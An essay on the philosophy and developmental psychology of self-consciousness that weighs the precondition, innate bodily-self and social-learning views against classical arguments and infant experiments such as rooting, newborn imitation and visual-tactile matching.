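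Avicenna's flying man is more relevant than the cogito to whether self-awareness is learned, because he has no past experience to learn from. Descartes was in his forties when he published the *Meditations*, so he had already had time to learn about himself. If Avicenna is right, self-awareness needs neither bodily sensation nor learning.

However, the thought experiment gives no independent reason to think he is right. Condillac's statue also begins with no past, and Condillac was sure that, with only a sense of smell, it would take itself to be whatever it was smelling. Each philosopher imagined a mind with almost nothing in it and reached the conclusion his theory required. Readers cannot decide between them by imagining the void themselves, because they have spent years moving about and touching things, and so they imagine an experienced adult deprived of sensation.

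The British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe described such an adult in 1975. A person floats in a sensory deprivation tank, under anaesthetic and with amnesia, and can still wonder, "How did I get into this mess?" This person has lost their memories and sensations but kept the ability to think about themselves, which they have presumably had since childhood. So the case makes it plausible that self-consciousness can continue without sensation, but leaves open whether it could develop in someone who had never had any.

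Thomas Aquinas had taken a middle position in the thirteenth century. He thought that the mind's presence is enough for people to be aware that they exist, but that they can find out what they are only by knowing other things. Someone who thinks self-consciousness is learned might accept this, since most of what children have to learn about themselves concerns what they are.

### Being certain of something and having learned it

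The cogito gives Descartes a justification for believing that he exists which survives every doubt he can raise, whereas the learned-correlation view is about how people become able to have such a belief. A girl may learn that seven eights are fifty-six from a teacher who turns out to be a habitual liar, but she can still justify the belief without relying on the teacher, by counting seven rows of eight beans. Similarly, a person might learn as a baby to think of themselves with the help of bodily sensations, and later find that their belief in their own existence survives doubt about all of those sensations.

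Descartes writes in the Second Meditation that the knowledge of his existence does not depend on things whose existence he does not yet know. This is true of his reasons for believing that he exists, but he may still have needed bodily experience as a child to develop self-consciousness.

Some philosophers think Descartes was not entitled even to the certainty that he existed. Georg Christoph Lichtenberg, an eighteenth-century German physicist and writer, objected in a notebook entry quoted by Mengaldo (2017) that we know only the existence of our sensations, ideas and thoughts. He wrote that one should say "it thinks", as one says "it's lightning". Nobody believes that an "it" does the lightning. Lichtenberg thought that saying "I think" already claims too much, although he allowed that people have to assume an "I" in practice.

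The logician Gottlob Frege answered that a thought needs a thinker, just as a pain needs someone to feel it. McGinn, in *The Cogito*, finds this answer appealing but objects that it shows only that someone exists, while Descartes concluded that he himself exists. If Lichtenberg and McGinn are right, the "I" in that conclusion must come from something other than the mere fact that thinking occurs, and people may learn it.

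In *Lichtenberg's Point*, Hennig instead takes Lichtenberg to mean that thoughts often come to people without their doing anything, as when a tune goes round in someone's head. This is no objection to Descartes, who never claimed that people actively produce all their thoughts.

In *A defence of Lichtenberg*, Merlo argues against the Cartesian view that a rational person who has the relevant concepts can come to know that they think, and therefore exist, just by being aware of their conscious thinking. This view assumes that the person already has those concepts. Even if it is correct, it shows only what someone with a concept of themselves can know, not where that concept came from.

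In the 1730s, the Scottish philosopher David Hume reported that whenever he examined his own mind, he found a particular perception, such as heat, shade, love or pain, but never a self. "I never can catch myself at any time without a perception", he wrote. He concluded that our idea of the self is only the idea of a collection of perceptions. Many philosophers have accepted his observation, which the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science calls the "elusiveness thesis", without accepting his conclusion.

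Hume's observation partly supports the learned-correlation view. If nobody can find a self by looking inward, children must get the idea of one in some other way, perhaps by noticing how their perceptions are correlated. But the American philosopher Roderick Chisholm pointed out that Hume reported his failure in the first person. Hume found only perceptions, yet he never wondered whose they were. Since he had not perceived an owner, he must have known in some other way that they were his.

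### The argument from circularity

The strongest case for the precondition view makes no use of certainty. It concerns what a learner would need in order to learn about itself:

1. To learn that my thoughts go together with my sensations, I must connect the two.
2. To connect them as *my* thoughts and *my* sensations, I must already take both as mine. Otherwise I learn only that certain thoughts go together with certain sensations.
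3. To take a thought or sensation as mine is to be aware of myself as myself.
4. So I must be aware of myself before I can learn that the two go together.
5. A process cannot produce what it needs in order to begin. So self-consciousness cannot be the product of this learning.

A story from the philosopher John Perry shows why the second step is attractive. Perry once followed a trail of sugar around a supermarket, hoping to tell the shopper with the torn sack that he was making a mess. The trail got thicker each time Perry went round the counter, but he kept looking until he realized that he was the shopper. The correlation between his movements and the sugar was good evidence, but he could use it to reach that conclusion only because he could already think of someone as "I".

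Immanuel Kant gave a more general reason for thinking that self-awareness must come first. If one person eats a mushroom and another gets a stomach ache, neither can learn from this that the mushroom was bad, because the taste and the pain have to belong to one mind. Kant thought that experiences belong together in this way only if the person who has them can recognise them all as their own. As he put it, "the 'I think' must be able to accompany all my representations". He agreed with Hume that nobody perceives a self, and held that the "I" in "I think" only unifies experience, so we can't learn from it what the self is like. Gueroult, a historian of philosophy, interprets the cogito in a similar way. On his reading, I can disregard any particular thing I am thinking about, but not my thinking, because without it I could not represent anything.

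Kant offers only weak support for the view that babies are self-conscious, though. He required only that the "I think" be *able* to accompany a person's experiences, which it may rarely do. He was also asking what unified experience requires, not at what age people have it, and newborns may not have it yet. And he held that people can be aware of themselves only insofar as they experience an orderly world of objects that act on one another. On that view, the flying man could not be aware of himself. If awareness of oneself and awareness of the world depend on each other, they could develop together, with neither coming first.

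Sydney Shoemaker, a twentieth-century American philosopher, reached a similar conclusion without a theory of unified experience. Suppose I have an inner sense that works like sight, and I perceive something angry with it. Before I can conclude that I am angry, I must know that the angry thing is me. I might recognise it by some feature, as people recognise themselves in an old school photograph by their haircut. But then I must already know that the haircut was mine. If I know this too by recognising myself, I need another feature, and so on. At some point I must know something about myself without having picked myself out from other things.

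Pain is a plausible example. Ludwig Wittgenstein observed that someone lying in a tangle of bodies might see a broken arm and wrongly take it for their own. But if they feel pain in the ordinary way, it makes no sense for them to wonder whether somebody else is having it. Philosophers now call this immunity to error through misidentification. People might still mistake intense cold for pain, but they cannot be right about the sensation and wrong about who has it.

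Shoemaker's argument is a problem for the rule "what obeys my commands is me". A baby would have to know which commands were its own before it could use this rule to find itself among the things around it.

The Danish philosopher Dan Zahavi describes a form of self-awareness that does not depend on recognising anything, which he calls pre-reflective self-awareness. Whenever a person is conscious of something, he thinks, they are also implicitly aware of themselves as the one who is conscious of it, even if their attention is entirely on the thing. Someone absorbed in a film is not thinking about themselves, but if asked what they are doing, they can reply "I'm watching a film" at once, without checking who is watching. Since this awareness does not treat the self as an object, Hume's failure to find such an object is no evidence against it. If all consciousness includes this awareness, a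 newborn that feels anything must have it.

Some evidence suggests that not all consciousness includes awareness of oneself. People with schizophrenia sometimes report that other people's thoughts are entering their minds, and some users of psychedelic drugs describe experiences that hardly seem to be theirs. Those who think all consciousness includes self-awareness usually reply that a patient with an "inserted" thought no longer feels that they are producing it, but still feels that they are the one having it. Critics answer that the patient may feel only that the thought is in their mind, as a stranger might be in their house. If so, patients mean it literally when they deny that the thought is theirs.

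### Connecting signals without calling them "mine"

The weakest part of the argument from circularity is the second step, that the learner must already take its thoughts and sensations as its own. To learn that the rattle of its lead comes before a walk, a dog has to hear the rattle and go on the walk, but it does not have to think "I am hearing a rattle". A nervous system can likewise register that a command to the hand occurs together with a feeling in the hand without representing either as "mine". Rescorla and Wagner's learning rule, for example, uses information about whether each event occurred, but not about whose it was. In Woźniak's account, the fetus also sorts its sensations this way before it has any idea of a self.

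A baby does not need to know whose commands it is dealing with, because it never receives anyone else's. Perry compares this with saying "It's raining". People usually mean that it is raining where they are, but they do not need to mention the place or even think about it. Someone who had never heard of anywhere else could have no use for the word "here". Proprioception likewise concerns only the baby's own body, so the baby could use it for months without representing itself as the person the information is about.

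On this reply, the sentence "I learn that my thoughts go together with my sensations" has two meanings. It may mean that I connect thoughts and sensations that are in fact mine, or that I also think of them as mine. Only the second kind of learning requires self-awareness, and a defender of learning can say that it comes later and builds on the results of the first, so the account is not circular.

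Supporters of the precondition view answer that this explains how a creature could sort its sensations but not why it would experience one of the groups as itself. The immune system distinguishes the body's own cells from bacteria, usually correctly, without being aware of anything. Learning to use the right word would not be enough either. Anscombe imagined people who each have a letter from B to Z printed on their chest and the letter A on the inside of their wrist. They use the chest letters to report what others do and "A" to report their own actions, so everyone correctly uses "A" to refer to the speaker. Yet they might watch their own actions just as they watch everyone else's, and never realise that "A" is *me*. Tannenbaum's creature, which learns "me" as a label for whoever is talking, could be in the same position.

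People use "I" to refer to themselves *as themselves*, but explaining self-consciousness this way is circular, because referring to oneself as oneself already requires self-consciousness. The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez calls this difficulty the paradox of self-consciousness.

One possible answer to the objection is to explain "I" by how people use it. Gareth Evans, a British philosopher, compared it with "here". On this approach, a thought is about oneself because certain kinds of information feed directly into it and it leads directly to action. A man who believes that Smith's trousers are on fire may feel sorry for Smith, but if he realises that he is Smith, he will immediately try to put the fire out. Anscombe's people have to observe a body before they can report what "A" is doing, but a baby pulls its hand away from a hot radiator without first finding out whose hand hurts. Learning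 could strengthen connections like these one at a time, without requiring a finished idea of oneself at any stage.

This seems to be the best answer available to the learned-correlation view, but it is incomplete. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever deny that "I" has any special link with action. A woman meeting Jones at the airport will wave at a man only if she believes that he is Jones, so other beliefs about who is who can matter just as much to what someone does. A critic can also accept that the baby's brain has all the right connections and still ask why the baby has any experience of being someone.

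That last question is fair, but it is not a problem only for the view that self-consciousness is learned. If evolution had built the division between self and world into the brain, so that no baby had to learn it, it would be just as puzzling why the baby experiences one side of the division as itself. The precondition view does not solve the puzzle either. Zahavi treats implicit self-awareness as a basic feature of being conscious, so he does not try to build it out of anything simpler. He may be right, but this is less an explanation of where self-consciousness comes from than a denial that its simplest form can be explained in that way.

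### What children could still learn

The implicit self-awareness that Zahavi describes is the strongest candidate here for something that cannot be learned. A baby could not acquire it by comparing its experiences, because each experience would already include it. It would begin whenever consciousness begins, which might be before or after birth, so this argument does not show that it is present at birth. It might also depend on how the brain matures. People also disagree about whether it should be called self-awareness. Lähteenmäki accepts that every conscious thought must be a thought for someone, but does not regard this as full-blown self-consciousness. A newborn could feel cold in this way without being aware of itself *as itself*.

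The argument does not show that awareness of one's own body comes before experience. Descartes could be certain that he existed while supposing that he had no hands, so his certainty cannot have included knowing which hands were his. If Avicenna's flying man landed and recovered his senses, he would have to find out that he had legs, either through experience or through an inborn sense of the body that the story does not include.

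Children can also learn most of what goes into a self-concept, such as their name, their looks and what other people think of them. The argument does imply that they need some other awareness of themselves to connect these facts to. A toddler who learns that Jennifer has a sticker on her forehead recognizes this as a fact about herself only if she realizes that she is Jennifer, just as Perry had to realize that he was the messy shopper. Her sense of her own body might make this possible, and the argument doesn't rule out that she learned that sense too.

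Awareness of one's own thoughts may be only partly learned. Descartes did not believe that infants could reflect on their thinking, and the cogito is compatible with this ability taking years to develop. But a girl who notices that she is thinking about lunch does not then have to work out who is thinking about it. Unless the reports of inserted thoughts show otherwise, children never need to learn that the thoughts they notice are their own.

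## The view that babies are born with a sense of their own body

A newborn that feels cold may in some sense be aware of itself without being aware that it has a body. Rochat (2019), in *Self-Unity as Ground Zero of Learning and Development*, argues that newborns are aware of their bodies too. He thinks they already experience themselves as one organised thing among other things, which he calls self-unity, and that babies could not learn as fast as they do without it.

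### What newborns are supposed to sense

Rochat thinks newborns sense a body that is bounded, situated and active. A bounded body is solid, so other things can bump into it. In a 1971 experiment he cites, babies aged two to eleven weeks pulled their heads back when a shadow on a screen grew as though an object were about to hit them. They stayed calm when the shadow shrank or moved as though the object would miss them. In a later experiment, three-month-olds leaned towards an approaching object if it had a large hole, as though to look through it.

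A situated body has a position and can move in relation to its surroundings. When a pattern streams past the edges of a newborn's vision, the newborn adjusts its posture, much as an adult in a stationary train feels as if their own train is moving when the one alongside pulls out. An active body can explore and get what it needs. Newborns regularly bring a hand to the mouth, and the mouth tends to open before the hand arrives, so the hand's touch cannot cause it to open. In a dark room with one thin beam of light, newborns also explore their own arms and hands.

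Rochat thinks newborns sense a rough layout of their bodies but cannot picture them. The mouth and fingers stand out in this layout because they have the most nerve endings and can move the most freely. This sense belongs to James's "I", the self that acts, and Rochat admits that researchers are still far from explaining how a "me" develops out of it.

Rochat infers from newborns' orderly behaviour that they have this experience. If they were merely bombarded with meaningless sensations, he argues, they would jerk about at random. But behaviour can be orderly for other reasons. Newly hatched sea turtles dig themselves out of the sand and crawl towards the brightest part of the horizon, usually the sea. An inherited link between light and movement could be enough to steer them. Rochat might reply that turtles also have a bodily self, but then having one would mean little more than moving in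 ways that suit one's body. Some of the evidence from babies also has simpler explanations. The psychologist Albert Yonas suggested that babies tip their heads back because they are following the top edge of the growing shadow.

Rochat claims that self-unity is a condition of learning. In one sense, this means that one baby must receive both sensations, and retain something of both, to learn that a hand on the cheek feels different from a blanket. The learned-correlation view accepts this. Rochat, appealing to Kant, also thinks that the baby must experience itself as a unit. The objection to the argument from circularity applies here too, because a nervous system can link a command with a sensation without representing either as its own. So newborns' quick learning does not show that they have a sense of self. To show that, researchers would need to find that newborns treat their own bodies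 differently from other things.

The American psychologist Andrew Meltzoff makes the bolder claim that babies are born with a representation of the body that sight, touch and proprioception share. Meltzoff and Moore (1989) reported in *Imitation in Newborn Infants* that newborns copied an adult who stuck out their tongue or moved their head, and kept copying after the adult had stopped. A newborn has never seen its own tongue, so if it is really copying the adult, it must somehow match the tongue it sees to the one it feels.

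The newborns Rochat studied could have learned most of what they knew in the womb, where they could already feel and move. But a fetus sees almost nothing, so it could not learn what a tongue looks like. Meltzoff's claim, if true, is therefore harder for the learned-correlation view to explain than Rochat's findings are.

### One's own touch and someone else's

When something brushes a newborn's cheek, the baby often turns towards it with an open mouth. This rooting reflex helps it find the nipple. If the baby rooted just as readily when its own hand brushed its cheek, it would often try to feed from its fingers.

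In *Differential rooting response by neonates*, Rochat and Hespos (1997) compared how five newborns and eleven four-week-olds responded when they happened to touch their own cheeks and when an experimenter touched their cheeks with a finger. The newborns rooted more to the experimenter's finger, and the four-week-olds rooted more to their own hands. Rochat and Hespos concluded that babies have an innate ability to tell the two kinds of touch apart, and that by four weeks they have learned to use it for new purposes.

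Five newborns is a very small sample for such a well-known finding. The two kinds of touch also differed in more than their source. The babies were already moving when they touched themselves, and a baby's fist presses on a different area from an adult's fingertip.

Touraton, Lejeune and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence of Self‐Awareness in Preterm Infants*, compared how 27 babies in a Grenoble hospital responded to another person's touch and to their own. The babies had been born about nine weeks early on average and were about a month old when tested. In one session, a doctor lightly touched the corner of the baby's mouth with a fingertip, five times in each trial. In the other, the doctor guided the baby's own hand to the corner of its mouth and slid it outwards along the cheek. The researchers expected the babies to respond more to the doctor's finger, as Rochat and Hespos's newborns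 had. When they scored the videos second by second, they found that the babies responded more to their own hand.

| Response | Share of time, baby's own hand | Share of time, doctor's finger |
|---|---|---|
| Head moves towards or away from the touch | 40.4% | 33.8% |
| Head moves towards the touch | 38.0% | 32.0% |
| Mouth opens or tongue comes out, with or without a head movement | 35.7% | 24.9% |
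| Head turns towards the touch with mouth open (full rooting) | 18.4% | 13.2% |

Only the difference in mouth opening was statistically significant (p = 0.005). If babies responded to both touches alike, a difference at least this large would occur about 5 times in 1,000. The preterm babies showed no reliable difference in full rooting, the response that Rochat and Hespos measured.

The result is weaker than its p-value suggests. Touraton and colleagues had planned to test 19 babies. Because the result for those 19 was close to the usual significance threshold of 0.05, they recruited ten more, two of whom they later had to exclude. If there is no real difference, a researcher who always adds babies when the first result falls short will still find one nearly 8 per cent of the time, rather than 5. The p-values also match one-tailed tests, which count differences in only one direction and are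 legitimate if researchers have predicted that direction, but Touraton and colleagues had predicted the opposite. A two-tailed test on the same figures gives a p-value of about 0.009, which would still count as significant.

The researchers report an effect of 0.20 standard deviations, which psychologists call small, but this does not match their own averages, which differ by 10.8 percentage points, or about 0.55 standard deviations, a moderate effect. Only 18 of the 27 babies opened their mouths more for their own hands. If each baby were equally likely to respond more to either kind of hand, 18 or more would favour their own about one time in sixteen. The study also lacked blinding, although any bias towards what the researchers expected would have worked against the result they got.

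A more serious problem is that the doctor tapped with a finger but stroked with the baby's hand. During the stroking, the baby also felt an adult grip and move its arm. Any of this extra stimulation might make a baby open its mouth.

Touraton and colleagues attribute the reversal to the babies' experience. They say that the babies, at about a month old, had already felt many touches around the mouth and so resembled Rochat and Hespos's four-week-olds. If so, the babies born most recently should have responded more like newborns, but the researchers found no relation between time since birth and preference. With 27 babies, they could have missed a weak relation.

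Rochat and Hespos took a stronger response to the experimenter's finger as evidence of a sense of self, while Touraton and colleagues took a stronger response to the baby's own hand as evidence of one. The trial's registration, which the website Syfrah reproduces, gives the main outcome simply as a difference between the two responses. A difference in either direction shows that the babies distinguish the two kinds of touch, but not that they distinguish them as self and other. A baby touching its own cheek feels the touch in both hand and cheek, and a reflex could respond differently to two sensations than to one.

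Researchers could test this by stroking a baby's cheek and palm at the same moment with two brushes, so that the baby feels a pair of touches without touching itself. If the baby responded as it does to its own hand, the pairing alone would explain the earlier results. If it responded differently, it would have to be using other information as well, such as the position of its arm.

Newborns also seem to distinguish their own voices from others'. Touraton and colleagues cite studies from 1971, 1982 and 1999 in which newborns heard recordings of crying. Other babies' cries can distress them, and they respond differently to their own. This is striking because a recording of your voice doesn't sound quite like the voice you hear when you speak, as adults notice when they hear themselves recorded. But a newborn has heard its own cry more often than any other baby's, so it may respond differently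 only because that cry is more familiar. To rule this out, experimenters would have to play a newborn another baby's cry until it was just as familiar, and then compare the newborn's responses to the two cries.

### Matching a touch to the sight of a touch

In *Body Perception in Newborns*, Filippetti, Johnson and colleagues (2013) tested 40 babies in an Italian hospital who were between 12 and 103 hours old and so had had very little time to learn. Each baby sat in front of a screen showing two identical videos of a five-month-old's face, in which a paintbrush stroked one cheek every ten seconds. An experimenter behind the baby stroked the baby's own matching cheek with a real brush. The real strokes coincided with those on the screen for 90 seconds and came five seconds late for another 90 seconds.

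Twenty of the babies saw the face the right way up. They looked for 54.5 seconds on average when the strokes coincided and 39.3 seconds when they did not. The other twenty saw the same face upside down and looked for 40.8 seconds and 46.4 seconds respectively, a difference that could easily be chance.

A baby can notice that two things happen at once without having a sense of its body, just as it can notice that a spoon hits the table when it hears a clang. Filippetti and colleagues included the upside-down face to address this objection. Babies who merely liked coincidences should have liked them whichever way up the face was, but these babies did not. The researchers therefore concluded that newborns detect such coincidences when they relate to their own bodies.

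However, newborns respond differently to upright and upside-down faces even when nobody is touching them, so they may have followed the brush more closely on an upright face and been more likely to notice its timing. The two groups looked at the screen for about the same total time, which counts against this explanation, but a baby can look at a screen without following the brush. A better control would be something that attracts newborns as much as a face does but is not part of a body. The researchers also discarded the rest of a trial once a baby had looked away for more than ten seconds. When they included those parts, the difference for the upright face fell from about 15 seconds to about 8, but remained statistically significant.

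Rochat counts this experiment as evidence that newborns have an organised sense of the body. Filippetti and colleagues are more cautious, saying they do not know whether the babies took the face on the screen to be their own. Their result is still difficult to explain by learning alone, because even the oldest baby was little more than four days old and had presumably never watched its own cheek being stroked. If the result holds up, newborns have either some inborn link between a felt face and a seen one, or an inborn interest in faces combined with an ability to notice when events coincide. The second possibility is compatible with the learned-correlation view, which has always depended on babies having that ability.

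### The dispute over newborn imitation

Evidence that newborns imitate would greatly strengthen the case for an inborn link between the body a baby feels and the bodies it sees. For decades, many psychologists thought Meltzoff and Moore had shown that newborns do this. In *Comprehensive Longitudinal Study Challenges the Existence of Neonatal Imitation in Humans* (2016), Oostenbroek, Suddendorf and colleagues tested 106 babies at one, three, six and nine weeks old. An experimenter showed each baby eleven actions, for a minute apiece. The actions included sticking out the tongue, opening the mouth, smiling, pointing a finger and making an "mmm" sound. Two involved only objects, such as a spoon that poked out of a tube.

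The researchers used eleven actions to test whether babies stuck out their tongues more when they saw a tongue than when they saw anything else. The babies did so more when they saw a tongue than when they saw the spoon or a hand, but not reliably more than when they saw a mouth open, a happy face or a sad face. None of the nine gestures the babies could have copied passed this test. When the researchers compared the tongue only with the open mouth, as earlier studies commonly had, they found apparent imitation at one week and at nine weeks. Babies may stick out their tongues at anything that interests them. In 2006 Susan Jones found that four-week-olds do it more when they hear music.

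Meltzoff and others objected that the study's design probably suppressed imitation. In *Re-evaluating the neonatal imitation hypothesis* (2018), Oostenbroek, Redshaw and colleagues dismissed these objections because they were raised only after the results were known. Meltzoff and colleagues replied in *Eliciting imitation in early infancy* (2018) that they had only restated good practice from papers already published, and that those papers would have led anyone to expect a weak result.

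Pooling the studies has not settled whether newborns imitate. *Does Neonatal Imitation Exist?*, a meta-analysis of 336 results from 33 groups of newborns, found a fairly large average effect (0.68 standard deviations). But the results varied widely, and none of 13 differences in method explained why. The results did differ depending on where the researchers worked. Either some laboratories use an effective technique that nobody has identified, or researchers have had so much freedom in how they collect and analyse data that they have produced a false effect.

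More recently, Simsir, Engur and Yılmaz tested 23 babies born slightly early and 27 born at term, all within three days of birth, and scored their responses without knowing which gesture each baby had seen. Both groups stuck out their tongues more when they saw someone do the same. The blind scoring is an improvement, but the test compared only two gestures, tongue protrusion and mouth opening, and the same comparison also produced apparent imitation in Oostenbroek's data.

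Imitation of one gesture would not show much about the body as a whole, because a single inherited response could explain it. That is why Meltzoff and Moore's report that newborns copied head movements mattered. Newborn imitation is weak support for an inborn map of the body until laboratories that disagree can get the same result with several gestures and a full set of comparisons.

### What develops during the first year

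If babies were born with a complete sense of their bodies, they should be able to match what they see to what they feel from the start. In 1985 the psychologists Lorraine Bahrick and John Watson placed five-month-olds in front of two screens. One showed the baby's own legs live, and the other showed legs that moved at different times, such as another baby's. The babies could not see their legs directly. They looked longer at the legs that did not match what they felt, so they could evidently tell the two apart. Among three-month-olds, some looked mainly at one screen and some at the other, which suggests that they noticed a difference but did not yet share a preference.

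The babies in this experiment preferred a mismatch, whereas Filippetti's newborns preferred a match. A common explanation is that babies prefer perfect matches while they are learning about their bodies, and turn to the rest of the world once they have learned enough. That may be true, but like the interpretations of rooting, it is hard to refute. It allows a preference in either direction unless it specifies the age at which the preference should change.

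Babies also change in how they locate touches. In 2015 Jannath Begum Ali, Charles Spence and Andrew Bremner buzzed babies' feet while their legs were crossed, so that the left foot lay on the right. Six-month-olds often moved the wrong foot, as adults do with crossed hands in similar tasks, while four-month-olds did better. The younger babies seem to have registered only which foot was touched. The older ones had begun to work out where in the space around them the touch was, and to expect touches on the left foot to come from the left. Yang, Ganea and colleagues (2023), in *Cortical signatures of visual body representation develop in human infancy*, also date the ability to place a touch in visible space to between four and six months. This is a problem for Meltzoff's view, since a representation shared by touch and sight should have placed touches in visible space before then.

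Yang and colleagues looked for a similar change in the brain. They showed 14 four-month-olds and 14 eight-month-olds a video of a hand being stroked with a metal tube. The video flickered 7.5 times a second, which makes the visual part of the brain respond at the same rate. In half the trials, an experimenter also stroked the baby's own hand in time with the video. The researchers measured the ratio of the brain's activity at 7.5 cycles a second to its activity at nearby rates. The felt strokes raised this ratio from 4.0 to 5.1 in the eight-month-olds, but it hardly changed in the four-month-olds (4.5 without the strokes and 4.3 with them).

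The felt strokes did not strengthen eight-month-olds' response when they saw the hand in a position their own could not have been in, or when they saw something that was not part of a body. So the older babies were not reacting merely to the match between seen and felt strokes. Filippetti and colleagues describe a study with a similar result. Babies of seven and ten months could tell whether strokes on a pair of lifelike doll's legs matched strokes on their own legs, but ten-month-olds showed no preference between matching and mismatched strokes when they fell on wooden blocks.

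Filippetti's newborns seemed to connect a seen touch with a felt one within days of birth, while Yang's four-month-olds did not. The studies tested different parts of the body and used different measures, and newborns may respond to faces with older parts of the brain, below the cortex. One of the results may also be wrong. With 14 babies in each group, Yang and colleagues could have missed a modest effect at four months, although their statistical analysis moderately favoured no effect.

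Rochat can accept this slow development, because he expects babies to keep adjusting their sense of the body as they grow and learn to reach. Slow development also does not show that babies learn by correlation, because the brain matures over the same months. Both groups in Yang's study had been seeing and feeling their own hands since birth, but the older group had done so for longer and also had older brains.

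To separate learning from maturation, researchers have to vary what babies experience. In *Baby steps* (2014), de Klerk, Johnson and colleagues did this with babies of seven to nine months who could not yet walk. An adult held each baby over a slowly moving treadmill, which makes babies take steps. Ten babies watched their own legs live on a large screen. Ten others watched a recording of another baby's legs as they stepped. The babies wore tutu-like skirts that hid their legs from them. Eleven more babies never went on the treadmill.

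The average contingency between taking a step and seeing one was 0.59 for the babies who watched themselves and 0.00 for those who watched someone else. Before and after two days of training, all the babies watched films of other babies stepping while the researchers recorded a rhythm over the brain areas for movement and touch. This rhythm weakens when people move and when they watch others move.

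If babies learn by correlation, the rhythm should have weakened most in those who had watched themselves. It weakened more after training than before in all three groups, with no significant difference between them. The researchers then looked only at the ten babies who had watched their own legs. Those with a higher contingency showed a stronger brain response, but the number of steps they had taken made no difference. When the researchers moved one unusual baby's figures closer to the rest, the relation between contingency and brain response was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.097).

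de Klerk and colleagues still conclude that babies probably form these links by association. That is more than the experiment supports. The babies with a high contingency were those who looked at the screen most while they stepped, and a baby who likes watching legs might have a stronger response to legs for that reason alone. The experiment also measured the response to other babies' legs, which is at most indirect evidence about a baby's sense of its own.

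This result is not strong evidence against learning either. The babies took about 300 steps on average, while adults in successful experiments of this type had 800 to 1,000 rounds of training with a contingency close to 1. The babies had also been watching their legs kick for months before the experiment. Another 39 babies dropped out, nearly all because they fussed, moved or gave poor recordings, which left the groups very small.

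### Learning before birth

Even the abilities newborns have may have been learned in the womb. Rochat reports that when a fetus brings its hand to its mouth, it sometimes opens its mouth in advance, which it may have learned to do through practice. Fetuses also twitch in their sleep. Twitches may be especially useful for learning because they often move one limb while the rest of the body is still, which could help the fetus link the resulting sensations to that limb.

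People who think babies are born with a sense of their own body disagree about where it comes from. Some think the genes build it, others think the fetus learns it, and Rochat seems to hold both views at different times. If a fetus has been touching its face for three months, both sides would expect the newborn to be able to tell its own hand from a stranger's finger.

Researchers could separate the effects of maturation from those of experience outside the womb by comparing premature and full-term babies. A baby born at 32 weeks and tested eight weeks later is as old, counting from conception, as a baby born at 40 weeks and tested on its first day. Their brains should be about equally mature, but the premature baby has had eight more weeks of light, gravity and being handled by other people. If both babies are equally good at matching touches they see to touches they feel, the ability probably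 depends on maturation. If the premature baby does better, it has probably learned something from sight. Researchers would have to choose healthy babies, because early birth can itself harm the brain.

This comparison would not show whether touch in the womb had already taught both babies something. To test that, researchers could use ultrasound to count how often different fetuses touch their faces, then measure how well each distinguishes its own touch after birth. On the learned-correlation view, those who touched their faces more should do better. But a fetus with a more mature brain might both move more and develop the ability sooner, so a positive result would be ambiguous. Twins might be more informative, because a twin often touches a body that is not its own and so has the contrast that Condillac thought his statue needed. If fetuses learn from correlations, twins should do better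 than equally mature single babies.

Experiments are easier after birth. Many parents put mittens on newborns to stop them scratching their faces, and mittens also dull the feeling in the babies' hands. Researchers could ask a randomly chosen group of parents to leave the mittens off. If babies are still learning which touches are their own, those with bare hands should improve faster. If the two groups didn't differ, that might mean only that the babies had learned enough before birth.

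The two views differ most clearly over objects that are not shaped like a body. Suppose that for several weeks a baby often watched a screen showing a wooden block that moved whenever the baby's hand moved, and that someone stroked the block and the hand at the same time. If correlation is all that matters, the baby's brain should eventually respond to strokes on the block as it does to strokes on a hand, but if babies are born expecting a body of roughly human shape, it should not, however well the block matches the hand. The ten-month-olds who ignored strokes on blocks do not settle this, because they had spent ten months with legs and only minutes with the blocks. People born without a limb provide the reverse case, since they have never had sensations from that limb to learn from.

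## The view that self-consciousness is learned through other people

A girl who thinks "I was rude to Grandma yesterday" is thinking about herself, though none of her current sensations come from yesterday. Southgate uses the word "concept" for representations like her idea of herself, which people can call up when the thing represented is absent, apply to new cases and draw conclusions from. Southgate therefore thinks a baby could use its bodily self successfully for months, to reach for toys for example, and still be unable to think about itself.

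Langfur, in *Cogitor ergo sum*, goes further and denies that bodily correlations can make a baby aware even of its body as its own. If you cross your legs, you have a distinctive feeling, but nothing in the feeling indicates that someone has it. The match between the feeling of kicking and the sight of kicking legs may single out one body, but it doesn't reveal whose body it is. Langfur also doubts that double touch involves two sensations. If you touch your lip, he says, you feel one sensation with a peculiar quality. Newborns may root less to their own hands simply because a hand near the mouth is familiar from the womb, where it never brought food.

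Supporters of the precondition view make the same objection about correlation, and conclude that self-awareness must come before learning. Supporters of the social view think babies do learn self-awareness, but need other people to learn it from.

### Being the target of someone's attention

Langfur's explanation begins with a baby of two or three months, face to face with a caregiver who is talking to it. He supposes that the baby is not yet aware of itself but can already perceive that the caregiver is attending. Attention always has a target. The baby can see a rattle that the caregiver is looking at, but when the caregiver looks at the baby, it sees no target and still has the impression that there is one. According to Langfur, this impression of an unseen target is the baby's first awareness of itself. His title, a play on Descartes, means "I am thought of, therefore I am".

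In Langfur's account, the baby comes to experience its body as part of the target of the caregiver's attention when the caregiver responds to what it does. If the baby smiles and the caregiver smiles back, seeing the smile draws the baby's attention to the feeling in its own face, and the baby experiences that feeling as part of what the caregiver is attending to. Games like "This little piggy" do the same for the toes. Langfur's evidence that babies can connect a seen smile with a felt one is newborn imitation, which Oostenbroek and colleagues failed to find. A two-month-old might instead have learned the connection from weeks of caregivers smiling back, but then the correlation between seen and felt smiles would partly explain how the baby comes to experience its body as part of the target.

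Langfur's view would explain why Hume could not find a self by looking inward. On this view, the baby is aware of itself as the object of someone else's perception, never of its own. It is also aware of itself as a perceiver, because it is the one to whom the caregiver appears and disappears.

The psychologist Vasudevi Reddy, who also traces self-awareness to being the object of other people's attention, found signs of coyness in babies of two to three months. They smile while turning their eyes and heads away and curving their arms in front of their faces, especially when someone starts paying attention to them again. In an adult, this would be self-consciousness in the everyday sense, but a baby might do it only because it enjoys the attention and has had as much excitement as it can take.

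Babies of this age also notice when someone stops responding to them. In a 1985 experiment by Lynne Murray and Colwyn Trevarthen, two-month-olds played with their mothers over a live video link. When the researchers switched to a recording of the mother from moments earlier, the babies smiled less and looked away more. The psychologist György Gergely objected that the babies may have noticed only that what they saw no longer depended on what they did, as they would if a mobile stopped responding to their movements. Langfur replies that babies smile only half as much at someone who responds to them without making eye contact. So eye contact matters to babies, but they could enjoy it without thinking of themselves as the one being looked at.

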